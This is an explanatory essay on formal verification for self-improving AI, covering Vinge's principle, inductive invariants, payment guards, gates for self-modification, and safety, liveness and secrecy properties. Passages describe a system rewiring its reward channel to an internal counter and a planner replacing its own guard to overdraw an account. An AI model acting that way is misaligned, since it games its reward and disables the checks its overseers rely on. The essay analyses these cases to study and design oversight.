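# Predicting what a system will do versus proving what will always hold of it: the limits of formal guarantees for self-improving AI

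## Two questions about a system: what it will do next, and what will always hold

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program will always meet some condition. Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has asked whether such proofs could cover an AI system that is more capable than its makers and can rewrite its own code. Nobody could predict every step such a system would take, but it might still be possible to prove something about all of them. A very small program is enough to show how such a proof can be possible even when prediction is not.

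A simple program counts upward from 2, checks each number for divisors, and prints the number if it has none other than 1 and itself. It prints the primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on without end. After it prints 1,327, the next output is 1,361. The gaps between primes follow no simple pattern, so in practice the way to find that output is to test each candidate, which repeats the program's work. It is much easier to show that every later output will be odd. Every even number above 2 is divisible by 2, so it fails the test. This argument depends only on the program printing nothing that fails the test, and doesn't require knowing which primes come next.

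We can try to predict a system's next output, or we can try to guarantee that something is true of every output. A guarantee usually carries less information than a prediction, but it covers all future outputs, and we can get it without running the program. For a program that prints the primes in order, we can guarantee that every output after the first is odd, though this still leaves half of all whole numbers as candidates. Guarantees are not always easier to get than predictions. Anyone with a computer can find the program's thousandth output, which is 7,919, but whether the program will go on forever printing pairs that differ by two, like 11 and 13, is a famous open problem.

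### Programs, specifications and proofs

A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out one at a time. The machine's *state* is everything it holds at a given moment. For the prime printer that means the number under test, the divisor it has reached and its place in the list of instructions. A *behaviour* is a sequence of states, from the first onward. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, a paper on programs that rewrite themselves, puts the step from one state to the next as a formula:

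s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Here s(t) is the state at time step t, a string of zeros and ones; Env is the state of the machine's surroundings; and F is a fixed rule built into the hardware. The prime printer takes no input, so it has exactly one behaviour. A program that takes input has a behaviour for each possible series of inputs from its surroundings, and a guarantee about the program has to hold for all of these behaviours, including those nobody has seen yet.

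A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "Every output after 2 is odd" is a loose specification, because a program that printed only nines would meet it. "The outputs are the primes, in order, with none left out" is far tighter. Whoever wants the guarantee has to choose between them, and proving that a program meets the loose one does not show that it meets the tight one they may have had in mind.

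Testing a program against its specification checks only some of its behaviours, while a proof covers them all. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes proof assistants, which let a programmer write a specification and then prove that the code always satisfies it, even in odd cases that no one thought to test. Researchers have used them on an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, all of them large. Kleppmann adds that engineers in industry seldom use them, even those who write software for medical devices and aircraft.

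For these tools, a *proof* is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity or an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a small trusted program called a proof checker can verify that every step obeys the rules of logic, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. This matters for AI because we can accept a proof from an author we have no reason to trust.

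The checker cannot confirm that the axioms are true. A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and that depends on its axioms and rules. If "0 = 1" is added to the axioms of arithmetic, the checker will still accept any proof whose steps follow the rules, including a proof that the prime printer's next output is even. Axioms about hardware can also be false. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the axiom is that a 64-bit processor's instruction pointer, the counter that marks its place in the program, goes up by one each cycle unless it overflows or a particular bit signals a jump. If a chip occasionally does something else, theorems that use the axiom may be false.

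### Agents, successors and dispositions

The prime printer has no choices to make. An *agent* does: it takes in observations and acts on its surroundings. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, so that a chess program's policy assigns a move to each position. Its *utility function* scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Schmidhuber's standard example is an agent that collects a numerical reward r at each time step until the end of its life at time T. Its utility at time t is the total reward that it can still expect:

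u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The E stands for an average, weighted by probability, over the ways the surroundings might respond, given the present state of the machine and its surroundings. In the same framework, an agent could instead score a course of action by its worst case or by its reward per unit of time.

*Self-modification* is when an agent changes its own program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent can in principle do this if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile enough means of acting. In Schmidhuber's notation, the program is a stretch of the string s, stored in the same memory as everything else, so an instruction can overwrite it like any other data. We can treat the change as building a new agent, called a *successor*, that replaces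 the old one. The word also covers an agent that another agent designs from scratch.

When a program rewrites itself, some guarantees can fail, and others can still hold but need a new proof. Suppose the prime printer has one more instruction: on reaching 100, it replaces the slow search for divisors with a quicker test, which accepts a number n if 2 to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n. Every odd prime passes this test, but so do some composite numbers, the smallest of which is 341, or 11 × 31. The successor therefore prints 337, 341, 347, and "every output is prime" is no longer true. "Every output after 2 is odd" still holds, but the old proof relied on the search for divisors. The new proof is that if n is even, dividing a power of 2 by n leaves an even remainder, which cannot be 1. Someone who knew both tests at the outset could have proved oddness for the whole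 run, since the rewriting instruction is just another instruction. People writing a proof about an agent that will invent the replacement later can't do this, because they don't know what the replacement will be.

The interesting guarantees about agents mostly concern their *dispositions*, meaning everything an agent would do over a range of situations. For example, "the lock opens for this code and for no other" describes a disposition and covers codes that nobody will ever try, whereas a record of who came through the door last month only lists acts. The term "disposition" doesn't imply an inner life.

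To say that a chess program is trying to win is to attribute a disposition to it. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) note that inspecting the machine could not have established that it would beat Kasparov, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. In their view, one can hope to guarantee at most what an agent is trying to do given what it knows, not how its interactions with the world will turn out.

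In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the point to systems that act in many domains. A toaster's designer can think through what will happen to bread. But people do millions of different things to feed themselves, and those acts can't be described briefly without mentioning their purpose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that good behaviour in a general-purpose AI may be similar, in which case no list of permitted acts will capture it and the specification has to mention consequences. They compare the AI's designers to an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, whether by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They doubt that any other kind of assurance is possible for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems, though this one sounds absurd, and they ask that it come from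 a procedure that declares an AI safe only if it is.

### Where the question came from

People worried about successors before any machine could build one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he observed, such a machine could design better ones. Schmidhuber's 2003 paper gave the idea a mathematical form with the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its utility. He wanted an optimal problem solver and was not aiming for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the survival of goals the central issue. In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a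 chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) asked how an AI might stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many rewrites. His model was the way engineers prove computer chips correct because nobody can patch a chip after it ships. People guide the proof and a machine checks it, and the result is just as reliable if the proof has ten billion steps. He suggested that an AI that could both invent large changes to itself and verify them to that standard might keep its goals in a way that others could know about.

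In a message to a mailing list, *Technical definitions of FAI* (FAI is "Friendly AI"), Yudkowsky (2005) had already proposed that "Friendliness" in the technical sense should mean an invariant that one can prove a self-improving system obeys. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. He broke the task into four parts: find a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible, build a system that proves it will keep to one of them, find a reliable way to turn a human intention into an invariant, and intend something good. The last part is not a mathematical problem. The others lead to three questions, which are best kept separate because a good answer to one can leave the next unanswered.

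A theorem by the logician Henry Rice limits such guarantees by ruling out any general method for telling what an arbitrary program computes, even for something as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because, as Yudkowsky remarks in the chapter, they choose designs they can understand. In his bridge example, civil engineers need to design one bridge that they can say will carry a 30-ton vehicle, and don't need to determine whether an arbitrary structure would. They can say "at least 30 tons" without knowing the exact limit, though he warns that rigorously proving this vaguer statement may take much of the same theory as proving the exact figure.

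An agent that means to improve itself must approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, and it may have to get this right a million times in a row. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent able to predict its smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. The agent must therefore base its approval on something more abstract than a forecast. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky observes that the difficulty arises even without a rewrite, since a chess player that decides to think for another minute must trust that its further thoughts will aim at winning, without knowing in advance what they will be.

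The 2005 message describes a case in which a guarantee holds but the system does not do what its designers intended. Suppose that a system provably keeps to the invariant "maximise the reward channel", and that its designers think of the channel as a green button they press when they are pleased. The system might alter the channel so that it refers to an internal counter, which the system can increase at will. The altered channel would still fit the formal definition of "reward channel", and the theorem would still be true. Yudkowsky wanted the system to check its code against the invariant and also the invariant against the programmers' intentions. He thought that 90 per cent confidence might be a reasonable target for the second check, well below what he expected for the transistors, and he said that he was still trying to work out how to do it.

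## Why a more capable agent's moves are unpredictable while its results may not be

*Vinge's principle* holds that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more capable one where perfect play is out of reach. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, quotes Vinge's remark that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

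### The argument and its premises

The usual illustration is chess. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. For a club player who faces a much stronger opponent, the argument runs as follows:

1. If she could name her opponent's move in every position, she could play those moves herself.
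2. Anyone who plays those moves is at least as strong as the opponent.
3. She is not that strong.

A player who could predict a stronger opponent's move in every position could play just as well, so a weaker player must fail to predict the move in at least one position. This argument doesn't establish how many such positions there are, and there may be few. A club player might guess 37 of a grandmaster's 40 moves and lose because of the other three. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008), who plays perhaps two games of chess a year, lists what he could predict about Garry Kasparov's play. Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn than his king's knight's pawn, and he will not leave himself open to checkmate on the next move. He probably won't leave his queen open to capture either, though Yudkowsky could be badly surprised here, since a queen sacrifice might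 have a purpose he had missed.

A chess player who could predict her opponent's every move would be as strong as her opponent, but equal strength would not be enough to make those predictions. Two equally good players may prefer different moves in the same position, and a perfect forecast would have to include the opponent's mistakes. Yudkowsky describes this as a problem of psychology rather than chess.

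Arbital states the principle for prediction "without machine aid". A commenter on the entry asked whether someone could learn Deep Blue's exact move by working through its whole computation on paper. Someone with the program and unlimited time could, but they would be running Deep Blue by hand and could use the answers to play as well as it does. The principle still holds, because that person is no longer the weaker player. Under a time limit, working on paper wouldn't help. If a machine examines a million positions a second and a person needs a minute for each, the person would need almost two years to reproduce one second of the machine's search.

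AI developers can run a copy of a system to see exactly what move it makes in a given situation. But this requires repeating the system's computation, and it only covers the situations they thought to try.

In some games the third premise is false. Many children know how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine, however powerful, can beat them. Arbital therefore does not apply the principle to domains so simple and closed that we already know the best play. Chess is open enough for machines to outplay people, and most tasks we might want an AI system to do are far more open.

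### Predicting the result

Yudkowsky can predict that he would lose a chess game to Kasparov without being able to predict Kasparov's moves. If Kasparov played black, the game would end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for black. The stronger the opponent, the more certain Yudkowsky would be of the result and the less certain he would be of each move.

The Elo rating system, which chess players use to compare their strength, lets us put numbers on such a forecast. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook of the International Chess Federation, gives this formula as a close approximation to the federation's tables:

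P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is a player's lead in rating points and P is the player's expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, and P is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 0.01, and P is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The current table in the rating regulations, which FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, differs slightly, with 0.92 for a lead of 392 to 411 points and a rounded value of 1.0 above 735. An expected score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

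Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could still use the formula to forecast a chess result, because FIDE calculates ratings from players' scores and their opponents' ratings. A strong amateur might give each of four possible replies from an opponent rated 800 points higher a 25 per cent chance, and still expect that opponent to score 0.99 points per game on average.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell which way the car will go, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different streets. His confidence requires a belief about the friend's goal, that the friend wants him to catch his flight, and a belief about the friend's competence, that the friend can drive and knows the city well enough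 to get there.

If the passenger is wrong about the driver's competence, the car could end up almost anywhere, whereas if he is wrong about the goal, it will end up in one particular place that he didn't expect. A friend who knows every street and is secretly taking him to a surprise party will get him there, and the better the friend knows the city, the more reliably the passenger's forecast fails. The Elo formula has the same weakness, because ratings measure only competence and its predictions depend on both players wanting to win. If Kasparov had decided to lose to a child, his skill would only have helped him make the loss look real.

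### Skill, noise and long computations

A chess player can be unpredictable and still play badly. Someone who chooses at random among 37 legal moves is as unpredictable as a player can be in that position, and will lose to almost anyone. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, in every position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and having a computer pick a move at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same whether he faces Kasparov or the computer. But he would expect to lose badly to Kasparov and beat the computer easily, because sooner or later the computer would make one of the terrible moves he thought unlikely but not impossible.

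This seems paradoxical, since a game consists only of its moves. Anyone who could follow the probabilities through every possible continuation would get one forecast for the whole game and would have to apply it to both opponents. No human can do that calculation, so Yudkowsky's beliefs about who will win contain information that his beliefs about single moves lack. The contrast also depends on how little he knows about Kasparov's play. One commenter proposed having Kasparov supply the probabilities instead, and expected the resulting random player to be extremely strong.

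A surprising move should therefore change our expectations in opposite directions, depending on who made it. Deep Blue estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one with the highest estimate. In Arbital's notation, if it plays z, then

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y,

where EU is the expected utility that Deep Blue assigns to a move, here its chance of winning. Suppose that its opponent thinks Deep Blue's best move would give it a 60 per cent chance and that a queen sacrifice would give it 10 per cent. Deep Blue sacrifices the queen. It must have rated the sacrifice above the move that looked like 60 per cent. Perhaps it thought less of that other move than the opponent did, but more probably the sacrifice is much better than it looked, and the opponent should now expect to do worse. If the randomised player gives up its queen, it has probably just drawn a bad move,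 and the opponent can expect to win sooner.

Other processes, such as the prime printer, are hard to predict even though they involve neither skill nor chance. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Stephen Wolfram's term for this, *computational irreducibility*, which means that some programs behave in such complex ways that we can't find out what they will do without running them. Even then, we may be able to predict their large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who built simpler versions of some irreducible systems that reproduce their large-scale behaviour while ignoring the small-scale detail.

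Nobody can follow all of a pinball's bounces, but we expect it to end up in the hole at the bottom because it tends to fall from wherever it is. The ball gets stuck if someone blocks the hole, whereas the friend drives round a closed road. A forecast based on an agent's goal can therefore stay right despite changes in the surroundings that would make a forecast about a pinball wrong, if the agent is competent enough to cope with them.

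### Whether unpredictable agents can be safe

Yampolskiy draws a pessimistic conclusion about safety from the same premise as Vinge's principle. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He proves by contradiction that a superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but adds that we can still aim for safer AI because we can make some predictions about the systems we design.

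Like the chess argument, the proof shows only that a person can't predict every decision. To conclude that perfect safety is impossible, Yampolskiy must also assume that nobody can guarantee a system's safety without being able to predict its decisions. The reply is that safety requires predicting a system's properties rather than its individual moves, and some properties can clearly be guaranteed without predicting the moves. For example, suppose a chess program lists the legal moves in a position and then picks one from the list. Its programmer can prove from the code that builds the list that the program will never make an illegal move, without knowing which move it will pick.

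Yampolskiy quotes several people who argue that a smarter agent's results may be predictable even if its moves are not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggest that we may be able to predict the consequences of running such an agent "by inspecting its design". Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy also quotes the observation that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

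Yampolskiy makes a better argument in the same paper, about the route to a goal. He points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of side effects. The friend who is certain to reach the airport, for example, might run every red light on the way. Knowing that an agent will achieve a good result is therefore not enough for safety, and someone has to specify what must be true of every step. That is easy for legal moves in chess, which the rules define exactly, but much harder for "does no harm". The reply removes unpredictability as an objection in principle, but someone still has to write the specification.

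Confidence that Kasparov will win rests on his record rather than on a proof, since few people know how he chooses his moves. For a thermostat, we could get fairly close to a proof. We know exactly how it switches the heating on and off, so we can derive that a thermostat set to 20 °C will keep a room near 20 °C, given a strong enough heater. We don't need to know when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

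Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new situation from a record of its past behaviour. They assume, generously, that the agent always picks the action it expects to yield the most utility, that the observer can measure that utility, and that the agent correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed. This understanding takes the form of a causal model, an account of which things in the world affect which others. The observer can't see the model and has to consider every model that fits the data.

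Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, treatment A succeeds for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The AI's owners now want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the existing data perfectly. In the first, B will succeed for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent, so an AI with this model will choose B. In the second, A will succeed for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so an AI with this model will choose A. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, even though its goal is known and it is perfectly competent in the old setting.

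Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which the observer can still rule out at least one action. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old data. But if the observer knows only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour can't rule out any action. The same is true if the agent's real goal might be unrelated to the utility the observer measured. If the two are known to be closely correlated, the observer can narrow down the agent's preferences somewhat, though less than when the goal is known exactly.

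Forecasts about Kasparov avoid most of these problems, because the rules of chess stay the same from one game to the next and anyone can check who won. Neither is guaranteed for an AI system that takes on new kinds of work. Bellot and colleagues see their results as a reason to study the models inside AI systems as well as the systems' behaviour. Deep Blue's programmers knew how its search worked because they had written it, but this didn't prove that it would win. An earlier version that also searched for wins lost its 1996 match against Kasparov.

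### Approving a design without knowing its acts

When Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it, they were engaged in *Vingean reflection*, which means reasoning about an agent whose exact actions you can't predict. An agent that builds a more capable successor has to do the same, so it can establish only general facts about the successor, such as "every move it makes will be legal", rather than specific ones like "it will move its queen to h5". According to Arbital, this restriction also applies to the successor's future observations and internal states.

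The standard model of a rational agent is poorly suited to reasoning about a more capable successor. Such an agent calculates the expected utility of each option and takes the best, so to evaluate a successor it would have to work out what the successor will do. In their MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation therefore fails as a model of Vingean reflection, and they turn to agents that prove theorems about their successors. They think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they chose proof because it seemed to them the best available formal model of reasoning abstractly about an agent.

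Even an ordinary upgrade to a chess program calls for both kinds of reasoning. Suppose a programmer doubles her program's search depth. She expects the new version to win more games, although she may not be able to name one position in which it will move differently. Her expectation comes from experience with other chess programs, and it could be wrong. But she can be certain that the new version will never make an illegal move if the old one never did, because she hasn't changed the code that lists the legal moves and the program still has to choose from that list.

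## Invariants: proving that something always holds without predicting outputs

In her argument about illegal moves, the chess programmer examined only how her program makes one move, but her conclusion applied to every game it would ever play. Computer scientists make such arguments with an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues explain in *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) that this condition must hold in every state the system can reach.

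Suppose we want to prove that a property P is true of every state a system ever enters. It is enough to find a condition I that meets three requirements:

1. Every initial state satisfies I.
2. If a state satisfies I, so does every state that the system can reach from it in one step.
3. Every state that satisfies I also satisfies P.

The initial state satisfies I by the first requirement. The second requirement guarantees that each state satisfying I is followed by another that does, so I holds for as long as the system runs. The third requirement then implies that P holds in all these states.

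A direct proof would be much harder. *Lecture 4*, from a University of Washington course that covers transition systems, notes that it would have to consider every reachable state, and so every path from an initial state. A program that receives one of two inputs at each step has more than a million possible behaviours after 20 steps. The three requirements involve only single states and single steps. We can often check the second requirement for all states at once with a little algebra, without working out which states the system will visit.

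If P holds in every reachable state, some inductive invariant proves it, because the set of reachable states is itself an inductive invariant. But this is little help if nobody can describe that set. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) notes that in most interesting settings no algorithm can always tell whether a suitable invariant exists. This limit is closely related to Rice's theorem, which the next section explains.

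### A guard for payments

Suppose a planner manages an account that starts with £100. The planner could be ten lines of code or the most capable AI system in the world. At each step it proposes to pay out some amount a. A short program, the guard, compares a with the balance b and makes the payment only if

0 ≤ a ≤ b.

Otherwise the guard does nothing. We want to prove that the balance b never falls below zero. Here the property can serve as its own invariant, so I and P are both "b ≥ 0".

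The initial balance is 100, which meets the first requirement. For the second, take any state in which b ≥ 0. If the guard refuses the payment, the balance stays the same. If it makes the payment, the new balance is b − a, which is at least zero because a ≤ b. The third holds trivially because I and P are the same.

This proof doesn't depend on how the planner chooses a. It holds whether the planner proposes amounts at random, tries to overdraw the account, or is far cleverer than the person who wrote the guard. It still holds if the planner rewrites its own code every second, provided the planner can affect the balance only by making proposals to the guard.

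The second requirement has to cover every way the state can change. Certora's tool for verifying smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, assumes that the invariant holds, runs one of the contract's methods, and checks that the invariant still holds afterwards. According to Certora's documentation, a contract can violate an invariant that passed this check if the user left out some of the methods. In our example, a monthly bank fee would be another way for the balance to change. If the bank takes £5 from an empty account, the balance becomes −£5, even if the guard works.

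### True properties that are not inductive

Suppose nobody pays money into the account, and the user wants to be sure that the planner will never spend more than £100 in total. It can't, since there is only £100 to spend. But the state contains the current balance and not past payments, so we can't express this property as a condition on the state. Quint's *inductive invariants*, a guide for users of a specification language, stresses that we must judge each state in isolation, without referring to past events.

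We can solve this by adding a running total t to the state. It starts at 0 and goes up whenever money leaves the account. The guard doesn't need to read t, because we add it only for the proof. The property is now t ≤ 100.

This property is true but not inductive, even if we add b ≥ 0. In a state where b = 50 and t = 80, both conditions hold, and the guard would allow a payment of £50, which would take t to 130. The system can never reach this state, because the account would have to have started with £130. But the second requirement applies to every state that satisfies I, including unreachable ones. *CIll* (2026) calls such states *counterexamples to induction* and explains that they are all unreachable if the property is true.

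The remedy is to strengthen the invariant until it excludes them:

b ≥ 0 and b + t = 100.

A refused payment changes nothing. An accepted payment of a subtracts a from b and adds it to t, so the sum is still 100, and b is still at least zero for the same reason as before. Since t = 100 − b and b is never negative, t never exceeds 100. The proof also uses the guard's other check, that a is not negative. If the guard accepted a payment of −£50, the balance could rise to £150 with t still at 0, and the planner could then spend all of it.

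If the user can make deposits, the claim that spending stays within £100 is false, so no stronger invariant can prove it. We have to change the guard so that it stores t and also checks that t + a ≤ 100. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) discusses an AI assistant that makes transfers under a similar rule, a daily cap for each recipient. The guard keeps a separate running total for each recipient and day. *DreamGuard* (2026) argues that many existing guards for language-model agents judge each action mainly on the current state, and so have trouble detecting risk that builds up over several actions. DreamGuard itself uses a learned model to estimate future risk, which may catch more kinds of trouble than a running total but doesn't give a proof.

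Finding an invariant can be tricky even for a tiny system. Frenkel and colleagues describe a game with a dealer and two players, each of whom either holds a token or doesn't. At the start, the second player has none. The first player can always pass a token to the second. In an "active" game the dealer can pass a token to the first player, while in an inactive game the dealer can pick up a new token at any time. A game never changes kind. The dealer and players can never all hold tokens at once, but this property isn't inductive. If both players in an inactive game held tokens, the dealer could pick up a third, so a proof must also show that this situation never arises. One working invariant is "either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has no token".

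The invariants are far more complicated for Paxos and Raft, two protocols that computers use to agree over a network. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport thinks they are worth the effort, because someone who doesn't know an algorithm's inductive invariant doesn't completely understand why it works (quoted in Surfing Complexity's *inductive invariants*, 2018). Researchers now also use language models to suggest invariants, as in *CIll*. A bad suggestion does no harm, because a separate program can check the three requirements.

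### Letting the planner replace the guard

Now suppose the planner can also propose a new guard, perhaps one that runs faster or handles foreign currency, and the system installs whatever it proposes. The guard's code is now part of the state, and "b ≥ 0" is no longer inductive. For example, a state with a balance of £100 and a guard that approves everything satisfies the condition, but one step later the planner can pay out £500 and leave the balance at −£400.

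As before, we can try a stronger invariant:

b ≥ 0, and the installed guard meets its specification.

The specification is that the guard makes a payment only if 0 ≤ a ≤ b, and changes nothing else. The earlier subtraction argument still works for payments, and it relies only on the specification, so it covers guards that nobody has written yet. The difficulty is the step that installs a new guard. The new guard has to meet the specification, and we have assumed nothing about the planner that would ensure this.

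The states that broke the proof in the spending example were unreachable, but here the planner can reach them at any time, so we have to change the system as well as the proof. We can add a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed modification. If the gate accepts a new guard only when that guard meets the specification, the second requirement holds again, and the balance will stay non-negative through any number of replacements.

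Replacing the guard is self-modification because it changes the code that the proof relied on, whereas a payment changes the data that the proof is about. The invariant therefore has to include a condition on the code, and the gate has to check that condition for each new guard. By Rice's theorem, no gate can decide correctly for every guard that might be proposed, but a gate can require the planner to supply a proof with each one, an idea known as *proof-carrying code*. If the planner can replace the gate too, the invariant also needs a condition on the gate, and the gate has to check its own replacement.

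Proofs of this kind exist for real machine code. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine instructions while the program is running, so the computer writes new code into its own memory and then runs it. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010) proves that two such compilers work correctly on a model of ordinary PC processors. Part of the invariant is that memory contains machine code equivalent to the original program. For the compiler that translates instructions only as they are needed, the invariant also requires that the code generator is present and that the record of what it has translated is accurate. Myreen could prove this because the compiler follows a fixed translation scheme, which he had to verify only once, whereas a planner that invents new guards has no fixed scheme to verify.

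*Specification is Law* (2022) proposes something closer to our gate, for smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Before creating a contract, a trusted service checks it against a specification, and it checks every later upgrade against the same specification before installing it. All versions of the contract therefore meet the specification, whoever wrote them. The owners can't change the specification after the contract exists, which simplifies the proof but also prevents them from correcting mistakes in the specification.

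Guards that change are also appearing in AI systems. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes safety measures that evolve while language-model agents are in use. Part of its "safety harness" is advice given to the agent along with its task. This advice may well improve the agent's behaviour, but it can't support a proof that holds for any planner, because some planners would ignore it.

### Safety and liveness

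"The balance never falls below zero" is a *safety property*, meaning a property that something bad never happens. "Every valid bill is eventually paid" is a *liveness property*, which requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise by treating a property as a set of infinite behaviours. A program has the property if all of its behaviours are in the set. (If a program stops, we treat it as repeating its final state forever.)

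- P is a safety property if every behaviour outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole behaviour in P.

No later deposit can change the fact that the balance was once negative. But a planner that has left a bill unpaid for a year might still pay it tomorrow, so no finite record can show that the liveness property is false.

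Many requirements are a mixture. Take "the planner pays nothing until the user approves, and the user eventually approves". The first half is a safety property and the second half is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. They used topology, but the idea is simple enough to explain without it:

1. Given a property P, let S be the set of behaviours whose every finite beginning could still be continued into P. S is a safety property, because a behaviour outside S has a beginning that can't be continued into P, and so can't be continued into S either.
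2. Let L contain everything in P, plus everything outside S. The only behaviours in both S and L are those in P.
3. L is a liveness property. If a finite beginning can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it can't, all its continuations are outside S, so they are in L too.

The distinction matters because we use invariants to prove safety properties, but to prove a liveness property we usually look for a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. For example, if there are five unpaid bills, no new ones arrive and the planner pays one each day, all five will be paid within five days. This proof depends on the planner paying a bill each day, whereas the proof about the balance worked for any planner.

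A guard therefore can't guarantee liveness for an arbitrary planner. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that only watches a system's steps, and stops the system before it breaks a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the planner proposes a payment, the guard can't tell whether the planner will confirm it later. If the guard allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a planner that would have obeyed the rule.

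Adding a deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties, because a missed deadline is a definite event. Schneider gives the example of a rule that sets a maximum wait for a resource. But a guard that can only block actions can't make an idle planner meet a deadline, and Schneider notes that such mechanisms cannot enforce every safety property.

### Keeping a secret

Our payment guard can leak information. Suppose the user wants to hide their balance from a shop, and the planner tries to pay the shop £50. The payment goes through if the balance is £80 but not if it is £40. If the shop knows about the attempt, it learns whether the balance is at least £50. Neither behaviour looks wrong on its own, so we can see the leak only by comparing them.

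In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave that name to requirements on the whole set of a system's behaviours. One of their main examples is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets not affect what other users see. Another is a limit on the average response time over all behaviours, since one slow response may be acceptable if the rest are quick. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about knowledge and robustness.

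Invariants can still prove some hyperproperties. We treat two copies of the system, running side by side with the same public inputs but different secrets, as a single system. We look for an invariant which implies that both copies have produced the same public outputs. The payment guard has no such invariant, because copies with balances of £40 and £80 respond differently to the first proposal of £50. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method, using k copies of the system, works whenever a fixed number k of finite behaviours is enough to show a violation. They did not find a complete method for all hyperproperties.

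Secrecy can also fail when a successor does nothing that its predecessor couldn't have done. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so seeing a 1 doesn't establish that the secret is 1. Suppose a new system always outputs the secret bit. Every behaviour of the new system was a possible behaviour of the old one, so it inherits all the old system's safety and liveness properties, but it reveals the secret every time. A gate that only checks that a successor's behaviours are among those already allowed would let this change through.

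### Code, acts, goals and outcomes

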